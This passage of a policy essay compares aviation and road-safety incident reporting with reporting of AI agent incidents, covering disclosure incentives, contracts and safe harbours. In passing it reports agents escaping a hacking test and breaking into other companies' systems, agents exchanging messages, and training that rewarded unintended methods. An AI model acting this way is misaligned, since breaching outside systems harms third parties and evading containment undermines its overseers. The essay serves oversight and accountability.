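- **Unequal costs.** A firm whose logs reveal serious negligence might lose 50 by sharing them. It would pay the fine, and the pool would lack the data that the others most needed.
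- **Detection.** If a regulator catches only one in five firms that hold back, the fine has to exceed 20 to have the same effect.
- **False data.** Suppose a firm can submit worthless records at a cost of 1. With a reward of 4.5 and no checks, it does better by 3 than it would with honest data.

The game also leaves out users, retailers and researchers, who would benefit from the pool without belonging to it. Their benefit strengthens the case for a public subsidy but does not by itself change a firm's choice.

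### Pilots' reports to NASA

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its way into Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for passing the details to pilots at other airlines.

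The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, responded by setting up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. It asked NASA to run the system because it recognised that people in aviation would be less likely to trust one run by the agency that punishes them, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. The FAA provides the money and legal protection, while NASA receives and analyses the reports, according to NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*.

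FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out how the protection works:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else sends NASA a report. A detachable strip carries the reporter's identity.
2. NASA stamps the strip with the time and returns it. It keeps no copy unless the report concerns an accident or a crime, which it passes to the authorities with the names included.
3. NASA's analysts remove details that could identify the people involved. NASA then publishes findings and alerts whoever can fix the problem.
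4. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still investigate and record a finding. The pilot can produce the strip to avoid a fine or a suspended licence.

The pilot avoids the penalty only if the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime, accident or lack of competence, and if no FAA enforcement action had found another violation by the pilot in the previous five years. The pilot must also have filed the report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it. The FAA's circular does not promise protection from private lawsuits.

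NASA has received over 2.3 million reports through the system since 1976. The monthly total now generally exceeds 10,000, though it was 8,846 in February 2026. NASA has issued over 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. It acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

A falling number of voluntary reports is also hard to interpret. Monthly reports to the Air Charter Safety Foundation, which runs a reporting programme for charter operators, fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. The foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggests that winter weather, holiday traffic and better safety could explain the decline, but so could people reporting fewer of the problems they see.

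The European Union's Regulation 376/2014 covers both compulsory and voluntary reports. It rests on "just culture", under which an organisation doesn't punish front-line staff for mistakes that are reasonable given their training and experience, but doesn't tolerate gross negligence or deliberate violations. Under the UK's retained version of Article 16, *Protection of the information source*, a reporter loses protection for wilful misconduct. A reporter also loses it for seriously disregarding an obvious risk and profoundly failing in their professional responsibility, if this causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety.

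The European Commission (2021) evaluated the regulation using a study that projected reporting trends from 2009–2015 to 2019 and compared them with actual reporting. Reports exceeded the forecast in every part of aviation that had to file them, and were about 10% more complete. Legal protection may have helped, but the regulation also covered more kinds of event than the directive it replaced, so the increase can't be credited to protection alone. The Commission could not say with certainty that flying had become safer as a result.

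The protection was the weak part. The Commission found that 11 member states had not named a body to enforce just culture, and it took legal action. Few countries had arrangements between their aviation authorities and their courts or prosecutors. In small organisations, readers could sometimes tell who an anonymous report was about from the events it described.

This last problem would be much worse for AI developers. A report about agents that escaped a hacking test and broke into a model-hosting site would identify OpenAI even with every name removed. Aviation's protection is also designed mainly for individuals, while most AI reports would come from companies. That protection might work better for an engineer who notices agents exchanging messages and wants to tell someone outside the company.

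### Better telemetry, more reported crashes

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has ordered named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes if an automated system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. The order covers systems meant to do all the driving under set conditions, and "Level 2" systems, which steer and control speed while a driver watches the road.

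NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer with advanced telemetry may report more crashes than one without it. A manufacturer with telemetry may learn of a deployed airbag almost at once, while one without it may depend on the car's owner to get in touch. If the owner doesn't mention that the driving automation system was on, the crash may never appear in the data. Companies also don't have to disclose how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel, so NHTSA's figures are crash counts, not rates.

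A manufacturer that improves its telemetry can look more dangerous. NHTSA's order requires a company to update a report when it receives new information, but doesn't require it to look for more. NHTSA does not claim that any companies have removed sensors to keep their reported numbers down, though the order does little to reward companies for adding them.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect on 16 June 2025 and made several changes:

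- Companies report the most severe crashes within five days and less severe ones monthly.
- Less severe crashes of the more automated vehicles count only above a threshold of property damage.
- When a crash involves several companies, generally only one has to report it, unless they have different information.
- Companies update a report only when they learn something new, not at fixed intervals.
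- They no longer file a monthly report when they have nothing to report.
- The form has fewer or simpler fields in places.

Some had speculated that the new administration would repeal the order. The law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* says the amendment keeps the order's basic structure but significantly eases some duties. Most of the changes remove paperwork that gave NHTSA little information. Ending the monthly report for companies with nothing to report does have a drawback. A company that files nothing may have had no crashes or may not have noticed them, and it no longer has to make a formal statement either way.

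Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the software version, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Outsiders would need the software version to tell whether an update had made a system worse, and researchers need an AI agent's model version for the same reason.

Some problems caused by automated vehicles don't involve crashes. On 8 July 2026, NHTSA told developers that driverless vehicles had repeatedly driven into emergency scenes and blocked ambulances, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). A company could improve its crash figures without fixing this. Two weeks later, the US transport secretary, Sean Duffy, asked Congress for mandatory safety management systems and national data-sharing, which could cover more than crashes.

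### What happened to the companies that disclosed

AI companies shared a good deal after the incidents of summer 2026, though often late. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes how OpenAI waited a month after discovering that an agent had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for a comment.

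These delays suggest that the companies thought early disclosure would hurt them, but silence carries a risk too. GovAI notes that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, breached companies and government evaluators as well as from AI firms. Suppose an incident does 5 units of damage to a company's reputation if the company discloses it and 20 if someone else exposes it. Silence then does less damage on average only if the chance of exposure is below 25%. That chance may be fairly high when an agent breaks into another company, because it leaves records there. It is much lower for a fault that stays inside the developer's own systems.

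OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack included facts that an opponent could use against the company in court. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI wrote that agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. It also wrote that its training had sometimes rewarded models for using unintended methods, which can reinforce that behaviour.

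Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in the same week, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents. The subpoena came before the report, and Hugging Face had made the attack public in July, so OpenAI would probably have faced an investigation whatever it published. The requests to preserve documents may help later investigators, because they make it riskier to let logs expire.

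The European case is more likely to discourage other companies. The EU's AI Office judged OpenAI's notice of the attack insufficient and opened an investigation, although the law may not have required any notice. A company unsure whether it has to give notice might now send nothing. But the AI Office objected that OpenAI had disclosed too little, so the next company might just as well send more. There is no good evidence yet of which lesson companies have drawn.

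In October, Anthropic itself told the government about its model's visa applications, the same month it filed to sell shares to the public. Bad news is especially damaging at such a time, though a company preparing to sell shares also has legal reasons to reveal serious risks. The White House task force responded by demanding immediate disclosure, and police in Philadelphia criticised how long Anthropic had taken to detect and report the false homicide tip.

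Developers also share some information privately. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to share information about flaws that could compromise an AI system's safety or security, threats involving unauthorised access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The institute found it unclear exactly how the companies use the agreement. Because the agreement concerns national security and public safety, it would not normally cover an everyday misunderstanding, such as one about dishwashers. It also doesn't include routine counts of what agents do.

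The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for these companies, argues in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that timely, usable information has to reach the right parties. A private group can do this with less risk to trade secrets, and it can exclude members that take information without sharing their own. Small deployers, retailers and researchers would still depend on what the group chose to pass on.

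### Contracts, access and mandates

A customer can require records as a condition of buying. *Contracting To Address Agentic AI Governance* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, advises companies that buy agents to specify in the contract who is the developer and who is the deployer, because the law may give each different duties. For example, the developer may have to keep technical documentation and logs, while the deployer may have to tell users about the agent and handle their requests about personal data.

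The contract can also require a record of tool calls, approvals, exceptions to policy, outputs and security events. These records should let the customer reconstruct what the agent did and compare it with an "authorized action profile", a list of what the agent may do alone, what needs approval and what it must never do. For the shopping agent, the profile might allow purchases up to £400, require approval above that, and prohibit sending card details in a message. If the log contains a £415 payment with no approval, the customer has evidence of a breach.

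So the developer agrees to keep evidence that may count against it, because it would otherwise lose the sale. The same records may also help the developer elsewhere. Mayer Brown notes that audit and testing practices may reduce a company's exposure to enforcement. But a contract binds only the companies that sign it, so the user and the retailer's bank have no right to the logs. Confidentiality clauses might also stop either signatory from showing the logs to a researcher.

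Access to a service can work like the closed pool in the ten-firm game. If a large bank accepted payments only from agents whose deployers kept auditable records, most deployers would probably comply, because losing the bank's customers would cost more than the logging. Warner's AI AGENT Act would attach a similar duty to large platforms. A small retailer lacks this leverage because deployers can send their agents to another shop.

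Reputation gives companies a weaker reason to share data. Meta has announced no penalty for leaving its voluntary scheme with the ICO. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to four layers of controls and audits. An audit at least lets a company show its records to one outsider without publishing them.

A legal mandate makes withholding data riskier for every company and removes the advantage of staying silent while rivals report. But Fischer and Presta find that none of the known breakouts clearly met the states' current definitions. Even a broader reporting duty would work only if companies recorded the events.

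### Should a report protect the company that files it?

A safe harbour rule protects a company from some legal consequences if it meets certain conditions. GovAI recommends trying such arrangements for AI companies that report early and candidly, and IAPS proposes protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting framework.

The case for protection is that a company that investigates properly creates evidence against itself. Hoefer points out that regulators and prosecutors could use this evidence, not only people suing the company. Without protection, a company's lawyers may advise it to write down as little as possible.

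The argument against this protection is that it can shield negligence. Suppose a developer expects to pay £10 million a year in compensation for damage its agents cause, and a £3 million monitoring system would cut this to £4 million. Buying the system saves the developer £3 million overall. If filing a report freed it from paying any compensation, the system would save it nothing, and the victims would bear the losses. It would be hard to tell Hugging Face that a candid report settled the matter when OpenAI had let its test continue despite the June warning.

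Protection from liability may also be a weaker incentive to share data than either side assumes. Fischer and Presta argue that companies mostly bear no responsibility when their agents break out and hack someone. The main US computer-crime law requires proof that an attacker intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, and when an agent acts by itself there may be no such person. If that is right, companies would gain little from protection against prosecution under this law. They may fear negligence suits more, because these remain largely untested for agents.

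The FAA can't use a pilot's report against the pilot, except in cases of accidents or crimes, but it can act on evidence from other sources. An AI regulator could adopt a similar compromise by promising not to base a fine on a company's report, while leaving victims free to sue and investigators free to obtain the original logs.

Aviation's terms would have covered OpenAI's earliest warning but probably not the attack. When a team saw an agent using a message board in late May, nobody outside the company had been harmed, and a report within 10 days could have qualified. The break-in at Hugging Face in July looks more like an accident, which the FAA excludes. Covering the warning but not the attack seems about right, because a report in May would have been far more useful than an explanation in August.

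The requirement for five clean years would suit AI developers poorly. A developer with one violation would lose protection for five years, a very long time in this industry, and would have less reason to report anything during that period. A regulator could instead withdraw protection when a company repeats a failure it promised to fix.

### Recording less when the logs can be used against you

A company can refuse to share damaging records, or it can avoid keeping them by deleting logs as soon as the law allows, storing tool names without the text of messages, or saving only a sample of sessions. It can also search its logs less often, which puts off any reporting deadline. Each choice has an innocent explanation, such as privacy or cost, so a regulator would struggle to prove the motive.

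A company can also change the product to suit the measure. Suppose the legal measure is the number of mistaken purchases an agent makes without approval. The deployer could have the agent fill the basket and leave the last click to a user who no longer reads the details. The count would fall to zero, but users would still receive the wrong products. A deployer might also pass the payment to another company's agent, so that the mistake appeared in that company's figures.

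NHTSA's 30-second window guards against one version of this. If the order covered only systems that were on at the moment of impact, a crash would not be counted when the car had handed control back to the driver two seconds earlier. A rule for agents could similarly count any purchase in which an agent chose the product, even if a person clicked the buy button.

No study appears to have measured whether AI companies log less because they fear how others will use the records. The evidence is NHTSA's warning about uneven telemetry and an argument from incentives, which ICLE also makes about privacy law. Companies also have reasons to log more. Pustozerova and colleagues expect some to keep more than European law requires, both for security and because it serves their own interests when they have to report an incident.

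Which motive is stronger may depend on who has the burden of proof. Suppose customers dispute 100 purchases of £400 each, and the agent was at fault in 30 of them.

| Situation | Purchases the deployer refunds | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Complete logs | 30 | £12,000 |
| No logs; customers must prove the fault, and 10 can | 10 | £4,000 |
| No logs; the deployer must prove the agent was not at fault | 100 | £40,000 |

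A deployer saves £8,000 by keeping no logs if customers carry the burden of proof, but missing logs cost it an extra £28,000 if it carries the burden itself. Courts or regulators would therefore make logging worthwhile if they treated missing records as evidence against the company responsible for them, provided the law had said in advance which records to keep. Companies would still have little reason to log near misses, because customers don't ask for refunds when nothing has gone wrong.
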